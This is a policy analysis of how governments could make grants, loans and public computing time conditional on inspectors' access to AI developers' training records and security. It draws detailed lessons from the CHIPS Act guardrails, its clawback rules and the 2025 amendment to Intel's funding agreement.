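# Making subsidies and public compute conditional on verification access to AI developers

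## What governments could ask for in return for public support

Governments can support companies that build artificial intelligence with grants, cheap loans, tax relief, computing time, land or permits. In return, they can set funding conditions, which are duties that a recipient would not otherwise owe. One such condition could be verification access, which is permission for outsiders to see the sites, records, staff or systems they need to check a developer's claims, particularly about which models it trains and how it protects them. The most detailed precedent for writing such conditions is the CHIPS Act, a 2022 US law that funds chip factories and chip research. It binds chipmakers and gives the US government no power over AI developers.

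Suppose a government owns a large computing centre and lets a developer use 4,000 AI chips free for 180 days. In return, the developer agrees that inspectors may check what it trains on them. Running day and night, the chips supply 17.28 million chip-hours. The developer declares training runs that account for 15 million. The inspectors compare that figure with the centre's own logs and find 2.28 million chip-hours unaccounted for, about as much work as 530 chips would do over the whole period. The gap could come from repairs, idle time and small experiments, or from a training run that the developer did not declare.

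The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedure is from published work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading developers, lists comparisons of declared and logged computing power among the records an auditor might see. In the example, the developer gets computing capacity it would otherwise have to rent, and in return the government gets information about training runs that it may have no legal right to demand.

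### What a verifier needs to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a verifier of AI rules has to establish. The scheme was written with treaties in mind, but the inspected party can equally be a private firm. The verifier must confirm that the developer did the training and deployment it declared, that the resulting models have the properties the rules require, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the developer has no undeclared clusters of chips. A developer that wants to cheat will target the weakest of these checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check would detect the cheating. The scheme covers only large-scale projects, meaning those that use thousands of high-end chips for months.

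Each check requires different evidence. An inventory of chips, or a registry of their owners, gives inspectors a total to account for. Records of the computing power used for training show how those chips were used. Inspectors also need the prompts, scoring rules and output logs behind test results, because they cannot repeat a test from its scores alone. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions of a model without its safeguards, to learn what it could do if those safeguards failed.

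Baker and colleagues' scheme does not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, so security needs separate attention. A developer may guard its public product well but leave its model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, comparatively exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's protections, so an inspector who looked only at the product would miss the larger danger.

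Staff interviews can reveal what documents leave out, such as whether engineers follow the written procedure when a release is late. Baker and colleagues judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, though how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. Monitoring through the chips, or through devices attached to them, could eventually reveal far more, but a determined party could probably get around it until research improves it.

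Partial access limits audits in predictable ways. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the relevant information into structural, procedural, operational and technical kinds, and warns that restricting access can leave an auditor able to judge only what a policy is meant to do, not whether it works. The paper is about a company's own auditors, and the problem is presumably worse for outsiders.

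### Project-bound and firm-wide access

Governments could ask for project-bound access, which limits inspection to what the public money paid for, or firm-wide access, which also covers the recipient's privately funded work. Suppose the developer in the example also rents 20,000 chips from a private cloud company. With project-bound access, inspectors can account for every hour on the public machines and still learn nothing about the rented ones.

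Project-bound access can show whether the developer used the public chips as it said, but it cannot rule out prohibited training elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, which they call an abstraction error, in which readers take a correct audit finding about one system as a finding about the whole company. Developers keep many models at once, including internal research versions and variants for particular customers, and the audited model may have fewer problems than the rest. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis.

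That is a sound argument about what verification requires, but auditors can now deliver much less. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an audit takes a few weeks or months, examines a single system and relies heavily on the company's own statements. The next level takes months at least and adds samples of training logs, records of how the firm allocates its compute, and interviews across several departments, but cannot detect undisclosed training runs. Finding most of the major ones requires the third level, a multiyear engagement with all company activities presumptively in scope. In January 2026, they estimated that this level would be ready by "possibly early 2027" if significant investment began soon. The fourth level, meant to withstand active deception, is further off.

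A government that signs a clause granting verification access to the whole firm today may acquire a right that its inspectors cannot yet fully use. Access limited to the subsidised project is more modest and easier to defend, since the public has an obvious interest in how recipients use what it paid for. This narrower access would still catch misuse of the subsidised machines, but it should not be used to certify the rest of the firm.

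### Why a government might pay for consent

A legislature could require developers to grant access by law, and the US Congress has considered doing so. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft of June 2026 under which the largest developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, personnel and systems. Fines would run to $1 million per violation per day. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says the bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July. It has not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other.

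Much of the federal government's access depends on developers' agreement. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation voluntary access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments but lacked permanent legal standing. A later joint commitment between the White House and leading developers is also voluntary, as Londono (2026) notes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. How voluntary the whole arrangement remains is open to dispute. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls an administration framework that was still unpublished in October a de facto licensing system for AI models.

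A funding condition would fall between voluntary cooperation and legal compulsion. Testing a finished model before release does not account for a company's chips or reveal undisclosed training runs, and a company that volunteers for testing can later withdraw. A funding contract can specify the records to be provided, the notice period and the penalty for refusal. A statute has the large advantage of also covering companies that do not seek government support. Statutory duties can be temporary, however. The auditing duties in the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

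Computing time has some advantages as a form of support that governments can exchange for verification access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that large collections of chips are easy to detect, that their output is easy to measure, and that their owner can shut a user out, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a trained model. The paper distinguishes three uses of compute in policy: seeing what developers do, steering resources towards some of them, and enforcing rules. Governments ordinarily subsidise computing time to steer resources, and an inspection clause would also let them use it to see what developers do.

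### When the benefit arrives

Different forms of public support reach the firm at different times, which affects what the government can still withhold or recover if the firm later refuses to admit inspectors. In the table below, a clawback is the funder's right to recover money already paid if the recipient breaks a stated condition.

| Form of support | When the benefit arrives | What the government can still do if access stops |
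|---|---|---|
| Grant paid up front | Once | Claw the money back, if the contract allows it |
| Grant paid by milestone | In stages | Withhold later payments; claw back earlier ones |
| Loan | Cash early, cheap credit until repayment | Refuse further drawings; demand early repayment |
| Tax credit | Once per investment, or yearly if it follows output | Deny future credits; recover past ones where the law provides for it |
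| Computing time | Continuously | Cut off the remaining hours |
| Land | Once if sold, continuously if leased | End the lease, or rely on terms in the sale |
| Permit | Once, though the firm may depend on it for years | Refuse renewal or revoke it, within the limits of permitting law |

If a government pays a $100 million grant in four equal instalments, then after the third it can withhold only $25 million from a firm that refuses access, and would have to recover the other $75 million through a clawback. After the fourth, the clawback is its only leverage. With computing time, the government can stop supply on the day of a refusal, without going to court to get anything back. But this threat weakens as the remaining hours run down, and it may not deter a developer that has since bought its own chips.

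Unlike with other forms of support, a firm usually claims a tax credit by meeting the terms of a statute, without negotiation, so the legislature would generally have to impose any inspection duty. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises a roughly similar proposal for data centres, a Senate bill of July 2026 that would make their tax benefits depend on efficiency and sustainability standards and disclosure of emissions and of energy and water use. The bill's conditions do not include inspection of AI training.

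### Will the firm accept, can anyone check, and will it last?

A bargain of this kind can fail in three separate ways, and a clause that guards against one may make another more likely.

A firm may decline the offer, and the risk of exposing trade secrets is likely to matter more to it than the direct cost of inspection. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year above that. These sums look small beside a large subsidy. Auditors can reduce the risk to trade secrets by working on company premises, on monitored devices and under nondisclosure agreements. Technical methods can also let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, but the trial that Brundage and colleagues cite, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, covered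 only small systems outside commercial use. Firms will want more support in return for wider access.

The promise may also be impossible to check or enforce. A clause that lets inspectors read only what the developer chooses to hand over gives little more assurance than the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do, and a contract could make such a refusal a breach. Evidence will often be ambiguous, however, like the missing chip-hours in the example, and a funder whose only remedy is to cancel the whole award may hesitate to do so. For uncertain findings, Baker and colleagues suggest graduated responses, from requests for clarification through focused investigations to temporary pauses and partial penalties.

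Lastly, the access may end too soon. An audit finding about an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Serious verification therefore has to be ongoing, but a grant or an allocation of computing time usually has an end date. After that date, the recipient's incentive to keep providing access is to avoid repayments and to protect its future support and its standing with the government.

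### The CHIPS Act's purpose, size and instruments

Congress passed the CHIPS Act out of concern for supply chains, competitiveness and national security. The US share of world chip fabrication capacity had fallen from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The act put $50 billion into a fund under the Commerce Department. Of this, $39 billion goes to incentives for companies that build or expand chip plants and more than $11 billion to research and development, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the programme. NIST's *Funding Updates* page gives $52 billion for the law as a whole because that total includes money that Commerce does not administer.

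The incentives are direct funding, loans and loan guarantees. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) reports that Commerce may use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion for the cost of loans and guarantees. That cost is what taxpayers are expected to lose, which is much less than the amount lent. The programme, CHIPS for America, could therefore offer up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees alongside up to $38.2 billion in direct funding, according to its slides. A separate tax credit repaid 25% of what companies invested in chip plants and chipmaking equipment. Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025, but the credit covers only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026.

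By the end of January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, and two of them also received loans totalling $5.5 billion. The largest awards went to TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung. Applicants had to show that they could finance and build, expand or modernise a semiconductor facility. A company that only trains models on rented chips could not meet this requirement, so it took on no duties.

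Governments drafting conditions for AI developers can learn from the sequence of the CHIPS Act awards as well as their size. The Commerce Department first signed a preliminary memorandum with an applicant, then examined the proposal, and then negotiated final terms. Twelve companies with a memorandum still had no final award in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. After signing the final contract, called the direct funding agreement, Commerce pays as the recipient completes agreed milestones. The last milestone falls in October 2033, so under the original design Commerce would hold part of the money for years. In this contract, recipients also accept the act's guardrails, which limit expanding chipmaking in countries of concern and sharing technology with them.

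## The CHIPS Act limits on expansion and technology sharing

The guardrails are two promises about parts of a recipient's business that CHIPS Act money does not fund. The company will not substantially expand chipmaking in China or another country of concern for ten years, and it will not knowingly share sensitive chip technology with certain foreign organisations during the term of its award. If it breaks either promise, the Commerce Department can demand the whole award back under the law's expansion clawback or technology clawback.

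Congress wrote both limits into the section of the U.S. Code titled *Semiconductor incentives*, which also includes a simpler clawback for projects that miss their start or completion dates. Congress left many of the definitions to the Commerce Department. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*, issued in September 2023 as Part 231 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, supplies those definitions and sets out how Commerce enforces the limits.

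A CHIPS Act recipient that builds its American plant on time and on budget could still have to repay the full grant for adding a cleanroom in China. A funding condition can therefore cover conduct well outside the funded project, as a condition requiring firm-wide verification access would have to.

### Which expansions the law bans

For ten years from the date of the award, the recipient may not engage in any "significant transaction" that involves a "material expansion" of chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. The statute lists China, Russia and Iran among these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Each recipient's agreement defines what counts as a significant transaction. eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, the government's online edition of the rule, showed the same terms in June 2026.

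The agreement records the capacity of the recipient's existing plants in countries of concern, and Commerce measures expansion against that baseline. For a fabrication plant, the unit is wafer starts per year, the number of silicon discs that begin processing annually. An expansion is material if new cleanroom space, a new production line or other added space raises a plant's capacity by more than 5% of the baseline. A series of small additions counts as a single expansion. A new plant of any size is a material expansion.

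Congress made two exceptions for legacy chips, which are older designs. Logic chips, which perform calculations, count as legacy if they are from the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. NIST set comparable thresholds for memory chips and packaging. Chips it considers critical to national security, such as radiation-hardened ones, never count as legacy.

The exception for existing plants lets a recipient enlarge a legacy plant until the additions reach 10% of the baseline, when NIST stops treating the plant as an existing one. Larger additions and new plants need the exception for local markets. It applies if the plant makes legacy chips and at least 85% of its output, by value, ends up in final products used in the market of a country of concern. Neither exception covers plants that make advanced chips, so their limit is 5%.

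The 85% test is hard to meet and also hard to prove. Chipmakers told NIST that they sell to device makers and distributors and often cannot trace a chip to its final user. Some asked NIST to count where a chip is first sold or shipped instead. NIST refused because a chip sold to a factory in China may leave the country inside another product, and it said that companies could develop the tracking they needed. A company that relies on this exception must therefore collect evidence it may have had no commercial reason to collect before.

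The ban also binds the recipient's affiliated group, a tax-law term that generally means companies linked by at least 80% of stock or voting power. If a recipient owns 60% of a joint venture in China, the venture would normally fall outside the group. But the ban would still cover the recipient's own dealings with the venture, and Commerce could attribute the venture's actions to the recipient under general legal doctrines such as agency.

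### A worked example

Suppose a company has received a $1.5 billion grant in full and owns a plant in China that makes 28-nanometre logic chips. Its agreement records a capacity of 600,000 wafer starts a year, so the 5% threshold is 30,000 and the 10% threshold is 60,000.

In the second year, the company adds cleanroom space for 48,000 more wafer starts, an 8% increase. This is a material expansion, but the exception for existing legacy plants allows it. The company must still notify Commerce, because the duty to notify covers expansions that the recipient believes are exempt. If the plant had made advanced chips, this expansion would already have broken the ban.

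In the fifth year the company plans another cleanroom, for 18,000 wafer starts. This would bring the additions to 66,000, or 11%, so the company has to rely on the exception for local markets. If the plant's output is worth $2 billion a year, at least $1.7 billion of it must end up in products used in China. Only $1.5 billion, or 75%, does, so the law bans the project if it is large enough to meet the agreement's definition of a significant transaction.

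If the company notifies Commerce before building and drops the project when Commerce objects, it owes nothing. If it builds anyway, it can owe the full $1.5 billion, with interest from the date of Commerce's final decision. The sum does not depend on the size of the excess over the limit, in this case 6,000 wafer starts, or 1% of the baseline.

### Which technology sharing the law bans

The technology clawback covers joint research and development, and agreements that license trade secrets or know-how to another party. NIST exempted several ordinary activities, so companies may still license patents (which are public documents), help set technical standards, support their customers and share work within their corporate family. They may also share what a contractor needs to assemble, test or package an existing product, since NIST judged that contractors who handle finished chips pose little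 risk.

The other party must be a "foreign entity of concern". The term includes organisations on several US sanctions and export-control lists, companies organised or based in a listed country, and companies in which such a country's government or residents hold at least 25% of the votes, board seats or equity. Whether it covers an individual depends on where they are, and NIST explained that it does not cover a Chinese national who works lawfully in the United States or South Korea.

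The ban applies only to technology that raises national security concerns. NIST's list includes silicon photonic chips (which process light), chips for quantum computers, and electronics that the United States already controls for national security or regional stability reasons. One commenter asked NIST to limit the ban to technology subject to US export regulations. NIST declined, arguing that recipients would defeat the purpose of the act if they did research with these partners that harmed national security, even if export law allowed it.

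The technology-sharing ban lasts for the term of the award, which may be shorter or longer than the expansion ban's ten years. Research and licensing that began before Commerce announced its concerns about a technology may continue if the agreement records it, although Commerce can make ending it a condition of the award. A recipient breaches the ban only if it acts knowingly, but NIST counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge and infers that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts.

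The statute applies the technology clawback only to the recipient. NIST saw that a corporation could have one subsidiary collect the grant while another did the prohibited research, so it provided for extra terms in the agreements. These terms cover any company that controls the recipient, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. If one of these companies shares the technology, Commerce may choose a remedy, up to recovery of the full award, whereas the statute requires full recovery if the recipient shares it.

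### From notice to repayment

A recipient must notify Commerce of any planned expansion that may be material. The notice identifies the parties and their owners and describes the plant's present and planned technology and capacity. The chief executive or an equivalent officer certifies it. If the company claims an exception, it must explain why. The rule does not state how many days before work starts the notice must arrive.

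Commerce can reject a notice that is incomplete or apparently false, ask for more information, or accept it and open a review. It can also open a review on its own initiative, using information from anyone. It consults the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, and has 90 days to reach an initial determination. The statute starts the 90 days when Commerce receives the notice, but the rule starts them when Commerce accepts it. The rule also pauses the period from when Commerce asks for more information until it receives a sufficient answer, so a recipient that answers slowly delays the determination.

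If Commerce finds against the recipient, the recipient has 14 days to request reconsideration, and Commerce then has 60 days to make a final determination. After that, the recipient has 45 days to certify that it has stopped or abandoned the project, and a false certificate is a federal offence. The whole process can take up to 209 days from the acceptance of a notice to the certificate, not counting pauses. Commerce can suspend further payments as soon as it makes an adverse initial determination.

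Commerce may instead negotiate a mitigation agreement, which amends the recipient's contract to reduce the security risk. The agreement might let an expansion go ahead with a cap on output. Commerce can waive some or all of the repayment if the recipient complies, and can recover the full award if the recipient breaks the agreement. Without a waiver, the award becomes a debt to the government, and Commerce can refer the matter to the Justice Department.

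These provisions favour companies that give notice early. A recipient that abandons a planned expansion within the 45 days keeps its award. If it has already carried out the expansion, the rule requires it to stop but does not guarantee that stopping will cancel the debt.

Recipients have no comparable duty to notify Commerce about technology sharing. Commerce has to open the review itself, and the recipient then has three business days to supply information unless Commerce grants more time. Commerce has no deadline for its initial determination. The recipient again has 14 days to request reconsideration, and Commerce must make a final determination within 45 days of the initial one. One commenter asked for a mitigation process here too, but NIST replied that the statute requires full recovery.

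Recipients must keep records of material expansions in countries of concern throughout the ten years after the award and for seven years after each transaction. A recipient that expanded in the ninth year would therefore have to keep those records until the sixteenth. Once Commerce tells a recipient that it is reviewing a transaction, the recipient must preserve all related records, including those its affiliates hold.

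### What chipmakers changed, and what the correction closed

NIST received 27 submissions on the rule it proposed in March 2023. In its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), SIA, the US chip industry's trade association, defended the exceptions for legacy plants in China as necessary to protect past investments and avoid disrupting supply. It also asked for changes to both clawbacks. The table compares the main terms of the March proposal and the September rule.

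| Term | March 2023 proposal | September 2023 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Material expansion | Over 5% more capacity, from added space or equipment | Over 5% more capacity, from added space or production lines |
| Significant transaction | Worth $100,000 or more, alone or in a series | Set in each agreement |
| Technology sharing by affiliates | Banned, with full recovery possible | Extra terms in each agreement, with flexible remedies |
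| Patent licensing | Banned with foreign entities of concern | Allowed |
| Term of the technology ban | Ten years | Term of the award |
| Records to keep | All significant transactions | Only those involving material expansion |

The change to the definition of material expansion matters most for designing a verifiable promise. Chipmakers objected that they regularly replace machines in existing cleanrooms, and that better machines raise output. NIST agreed to count capacity only when it comes from added space or production lines, partly because cleanroom space stays stable from month to month and is "substantially easier to monitor". This gave NIST a measure that outsiders could check, but a recipient can now raise a plant's output by more than 5% through better equipment alone without breaking the ban. A government that limits AI training would face a similar choice between counting chips,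 which are visible, and measuring the work they do, which is closer to what it wants to limit.

NIST rejected every request from commenters to raise the 5% threshold, to raise the 10% threshold to 15% or 25%, or to lower the local-market test from 85% to 70% or 50%. It did so mostly because extra legacy capacity in countries of concern could destabilise chip markets and leave the US military and critical infrastructure dependent on foreign supply. It also refused to exempt fundamental research and research using published information, because joint work could still advance the technology.

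Because of a drafting error, the September rule defined material expansion as an increase in the capacity of "an existing facility". A company barred from adding 6% to an advanced plant in China might have argued that it could build a new one instead. NIST's December 2023 correction added "any construction of a new facility" to the definition. The local-market exception for legacy chips still applies to new plants.

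NIST published the correction on 28 December, about a month after the rule took effect, and did not invite further comments. US law usually requires agencies to consult the public before changing a rule, but it exempts rules about grants, loans and contracts. Agencies can therefore correct funding conditions faster than ordinary regulations, at least until the government signs agreements, which it can't amend without the recipient's consent.

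### The same ban in the tax code

The chip investment tax credit has its own version of the expansion ban, which also binds companies that never applied for a grant. Under the recapture rule in the IRS's *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024), if a company materially expands chipmaking in a country of concern within ten years of bringing the subsidised property into use, its tax bill for that year rises by the full credit it received for that property. The company avoids this if it shows that it stopped or abandoned the transaction within 45 days of an official finding. Congress exempted certain expansions that mainly involve legacy chips, and did not add an equivalent of the technology clawback to the tax credit.

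If the company in the example had also claimed the credit, at the original 25% rate, on $4 billion of investment, it would have received $1 billion. If its expansion in China broke both rules, it could owe $2.5 billion in total. The tax authorities took many of their definitions from Commerce, but the statutes word their exceptions for legacy chips differently, so an expansion could in principle break one rule and not the other.

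The two periods also start at different times. A company that won its grant in December 2024 and brought its plant into use in 2028 would be under the grant's ban until 2034 and the tax rule until 2038. One commenter asked NIST to align the periods, but NIST declined because Congress had set the grant's term by statute.

### How Commerce would learn of a violation

Both guardrails are promises not to do something, and the government has to find out if a company breaks them. Commerce relies largely on recipients to notify it of expansions. It can also demand records, which a company must agree to provide to be eligible for an award. The guardrail provisions do not give officials a right to enter a plant in China, although individual contracts can add inspection rights.

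NIST estimated that the rule would affect fewer than ten firms. It assumed that companies would submit at most ten notices a year, each taking two hours to prepare, and that reviewing them would cost the government about $110,000 a year. It predicted that "few, if any" recipients would break the bans, because they would fear having to repay the money and damaging their reputations. It also counted on outsiders to notice violations, because chip plants need expensive equipment and take several years to bring into operation, and the trade press follows such investments closely.

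That forecast was made before the awards, and the public can see little of how it has turned out. Commerce must tell the relevant committees of Congress within 60 days if it finds that a recipient has broken the expansion ban. The law otherwise keeps the information recipients supply confidential, except in legal proceedings or when the company consents to disclosure. An absence of public cases could mean that recipients fully complied, that they quietly abandoned planned expansions, or that Commerce missed violations.

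Self-reporting is more credible for expansions than for technology sharing, because research teams can exchange know-how without any visible construction. Much of AI development is closer to technology sharing in this respect. Outsiders may well notice a new data centre, but a prohibited training run inside an existing one could finish within months and leave little for the trade press to see. A government that applied the CHIPS Act guardrails to AI developers would get a promise backed by a heavy penalty, but it would still need verification access to learn whether a developer had kept that promise.

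## How CHIPS Act conditions changed after the awards were signed

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), signed on 25 November 2024, gave the Commerce Department the right to inspect Intel's subsidised chip plants. The department gave up that right only nine months later, in an amendment signed on 27 August 2025. Both sides agreed to the change as part of a deal that made the US government a large shareholder in Intel. The company had not repaid its grant or left the programme.

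### The deal of August 2025

Under the original contract, Commerce would pay Intel up to $7.865 billion in stages as work progressed on plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. It had paid $2.17 billion when Intel asked for the rest early. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 25 August, a notice to investors, Commerce agreed to release the remaining $5.695 billion without waiting for construction milestones. The government would also pay Intel about $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, a Defense Department programme for chips needed for national security. That programme kept its own conditions.

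In return, Intel issued 274.6 million shares to Commerce and put another 158.7 million in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. The Congressional Research Service puts the full stake at 9.9%, which makes the government Intel's largest shareholder. Commerce must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except in a few cases, such as a proposal to end the company's relationship with the government. Intel's summary of the agreement mentions no board seat and no right to company information.

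Commerce also received warrants, which give it the right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its own chipmaking business falls below 51% within five years. According to the Congressional Research Service, Intel's finance chief described the conversion to equity as a way to deter the company from selling that business. This deterrent needs little inspection, because a listed company can hardly sell half of its chipmaking business in secret.

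Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August, filed after the deal closed, contains the amendment to the 2024 contract. Intel and Commerce describe the revised terms there as partial consideration for the shares and warrants, which means Commerce obtained its stake partly by giving up conditions.

### What the amendment removed

The table compares the main terms before and after the amendment. The period of performance is when many of Intel's duties applied.

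| Term | November 2024 contract | After the August 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, after milestones | The whole remaining sum, once Intel certified its past spending |
| Completion of a project | Milestones finished to Commerce's satisfaction | $7.865 billion of eligible spending across all projects |
| Spending that counts | From 6 February 2024 | From 28 February 2023 |
| Period of performance | Until five years after completion | Until completion |
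| Upside sharing | Intel owed Commerce part of a project's cash flow above a threshold | None |
| Site visits and access to books | Yes | None under the contract |
| Regular reports | Yes | None under the contract |
| Share buybacks | Mostly banned for two years, then limited for three | Banned only with award money |
| Ban on expansion in countries of concern | Ten years | Ten years |

The amendment deleted Article 7, which contained the inspection clause. Inspection would probably have ended even if the parties had kept that article, because the 2024 contract granted access only while upside sharing lasted, and the amendment ended the upside-sharing term at completion.

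Intel can now also move money between projects, as long as none receives more than $3 billion. It could, for example, spend all $1.5 billion of the Ohio award on Fab 62, one of its new plants in Arizona. The 2024 contract had assigned a fixed sum to each site or group of plants and released it as work there advanced.

Commerce and Intel kept the clawback for late completion but changed the definition of completion. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, so every project counts as complete under the new definition, even if the plant is unfinished. Commerce could therefore hardly use the clawback against an unfinished plant. The amendment kept the original clawback dates. Under the 2024 contract, changing them would have been subject to rules on waivers and notice to Congress.

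The exchange may well have favoured the government financially. Upside sharing would have paid nothing unless a project's cash flow passed the threshold, and the contract capped the payments at 75% of what Commerce had paid for that project. Oregon was exempt, so Commerce could have received at most about $4.5 billion. The shares Intel issued at closing were worth $5.7 billion at the agreed price of $20.74 each, which was below the market price.

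Equity also reduces the information a funder needs. To calculate upside sharing, Commerce needed audited cash flow figures for each project, whereas a shareholder can follow the share price. But a government that gave up verification access in exchange for shares could make a profit without learning what an AI developer had trained or how well it protected its models.

### What Commerce can still check

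The August agreement released Intel from its duties "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law", and that legal limit seems to explain most of the duties that remained. The amendment kept the guardrails in Annex C of the contract, the limits on how Intel may use award money, the ban on Intel becoming a foreign entity of concern, and the workforce commitments that the CHIPS Act requires.

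Because Annex C remains in force, Intel must still notify Commerce of planned expansions in countries of concern, keep records of them and answer questions during a review. If Intel fails to preserve records of a transaction under review, Commerce may treat the missing records as evidence against Intel under the contract.

The CHIPS Act itself provides two further checks. It requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, to carry out regular audits, and it authorises compliance reviews connected with the expansion ban. Article 7 had required Intel to cooperate with reasonable requests for information in both. The amendment removed that requirement. It could not change the statute, so the auditors keep their mandate, but they can no longer rely on a contract term for access to Intel's sites and books.

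The limits on award money are now harder to enforce. Intel no longer has a contractual duty to submit invoices, report on its projects or keep spending records for three years after the period of performance. Commerce relies mainly on the certificate from an Intel officer, backed by legal penalties for false claims.

Intel's amended contract restricts only how it uses the grant. Intel could therefore spend the grant on a plant it would have built anyway, and use the money it saved to buy back shares. The 2024 contract had largely prevented this by restricting buybacks across the whole company, regardless of where the money came from.

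Commerce lost its contractual right to send its own staff to check whether Intel is keeping its promises. It can still require notices and records about expansion in China, and it can still recover the award.

The government's new role as an Intel shareholder could also affect enforcement. If Commerce clawed back the full $7.865 billion and Intel's market value fell by the same amount, a 9.9% stake would lose about $780 million. The government would still recover far more than it lost, but officials who had presented the stake as a good investment might hesitate to damage it.

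### An unclear end date for the technology ban

It is less clear how long the ban on technology sharing lasts. Under the 2024 contract, the ban applies until the period of performance ends, which originally meant five years after a project was complete. Under the amendment, the period ends when Intel's eligible spending reaches $7.865 billion, and Intel certified in August 2025 that it had already spent that much. On a literal reading of the amended contract, the ban had expired by the time Commerce released the money.

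Annex C does not set a separate end date that would prevent this result. The contract's survival clause, which keeps certain duties in force after the contract ends, does not prevent it either, because it covers the ban on expansion but expressly excludes the ban on technology sharing.

Yet Intel told investors two days after signing the amendment that the restrictions on joint research and licensing would continue. There are good reasons to accept Intel's statement. The parties kept the whole of Annex C "in full force and effect", which they would be unlikely to do if the ban in it had just expired. They also agreed to release Intel only as far as the law allowed, and the CHIPS Act requires a technology clawback. The August 2025 documents do not resolve the conflict, though the parties may have settled it since.

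The expansion ban avoids this problem because it runs for ten years from the award date, whatever happens to the projects. A fixed end date would protect an inspection duty in the same way. If the duty instead lasted "until project completion", a later change to the meaning of completion could end it early, even if nobody meant to remove it.

### What happened to the other recipients

Intel's amendment was part of a wider change in policy. In March 2025, President Trump urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce debt or for other purposes. Later that month, he set up an office within the Commerce Department, which the White House said would negotiate better deals than the previous administration had. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that awards worth 4% or less of a project's total value seemed more appropriate. According to Government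 Accountability Office figures cited by the Congressional Research Service, only two of the 40 funded projects had awards worth 5% or less.

A company can reach the 4% level by accepting a smaller award or by promising to invest more. TSMC and Micron promised to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million from Commerce. Samsung has announced no change. Its award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of a planned $37 billion investment, so it would have to invest roughly $118 billion to reach 4% without accepting a smaller award. By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or reduced. GlobalFoundries, another recipient, said in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in it.

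Intel's case may not be typical of the whole programme. The announced changes at TSMC and Micron concern the size of their investments and awards, and do not show whether either company's inspection terms changed.

Outsiders can study Intel's amendment in detail because the company had to report a major contract to its investors. A privately held AI developer would not usually have the same duty. Unless the funding law required publication, the developer and a government department could agree to end inspections without telling the public.

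### Equity and conditions in a 2026 award

One newer contract combines government equity with several conditions that Commerce dropped for Intel. In USA Rare Earth's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2026), signed on 3 June, Commerce offers up to $277 million of CHIPS Act money for a rare-earth mine in Texas and for plants that make metals and magnets. The company has to give Commerce equity, and it has to reach milestones before it can collect the money.

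After each payment request, Commerce has up to 90 days to decide whether the company has reached the milestone and met the other conditions. If it approves the request, it must pay within 30 days. It can refuse if the company has not met the conditions. Commerce can therefore withhold money while work continues, a power it gave up over Intel when it paid the rest of that company's award.

The contract also contains reporting duties, guardrails, and restrictions on share buybacks and dividends. It has no section on upside sharing, which equity appears to have replaced. The contract's headings include reporting but not inspection, and a company can owe regular reports without having to admit inspectors.

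Even so, the USA Rare Earth award shows that a government can take shares and still impose conditions. Intel's terms may have differed more because of timing. USA Rare Earth was seeking money for work still to be done, so Commerce could use milestones to control the spending. Intel could certify that it had already spent more than the full award.

### When the funder gives up the condition

A recipient that no longer needs public money may escape its duties by refusing further payments or repaying what it has received. Intel did neither. It was financially weak in 2025 and wanted its money sooner, so Commerce was well placed to insist on keeping the inspection clause, but chose to take shares instead.

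The 2024 contract protected the inspection clause better if Intel wanted to leave than if the government changed its mind. If Intel had defaulted on a project and settled by repaying that project's money, the clause would still have applied to the project. But Intel and Commerce could remove the clause just by signing a written amendment.

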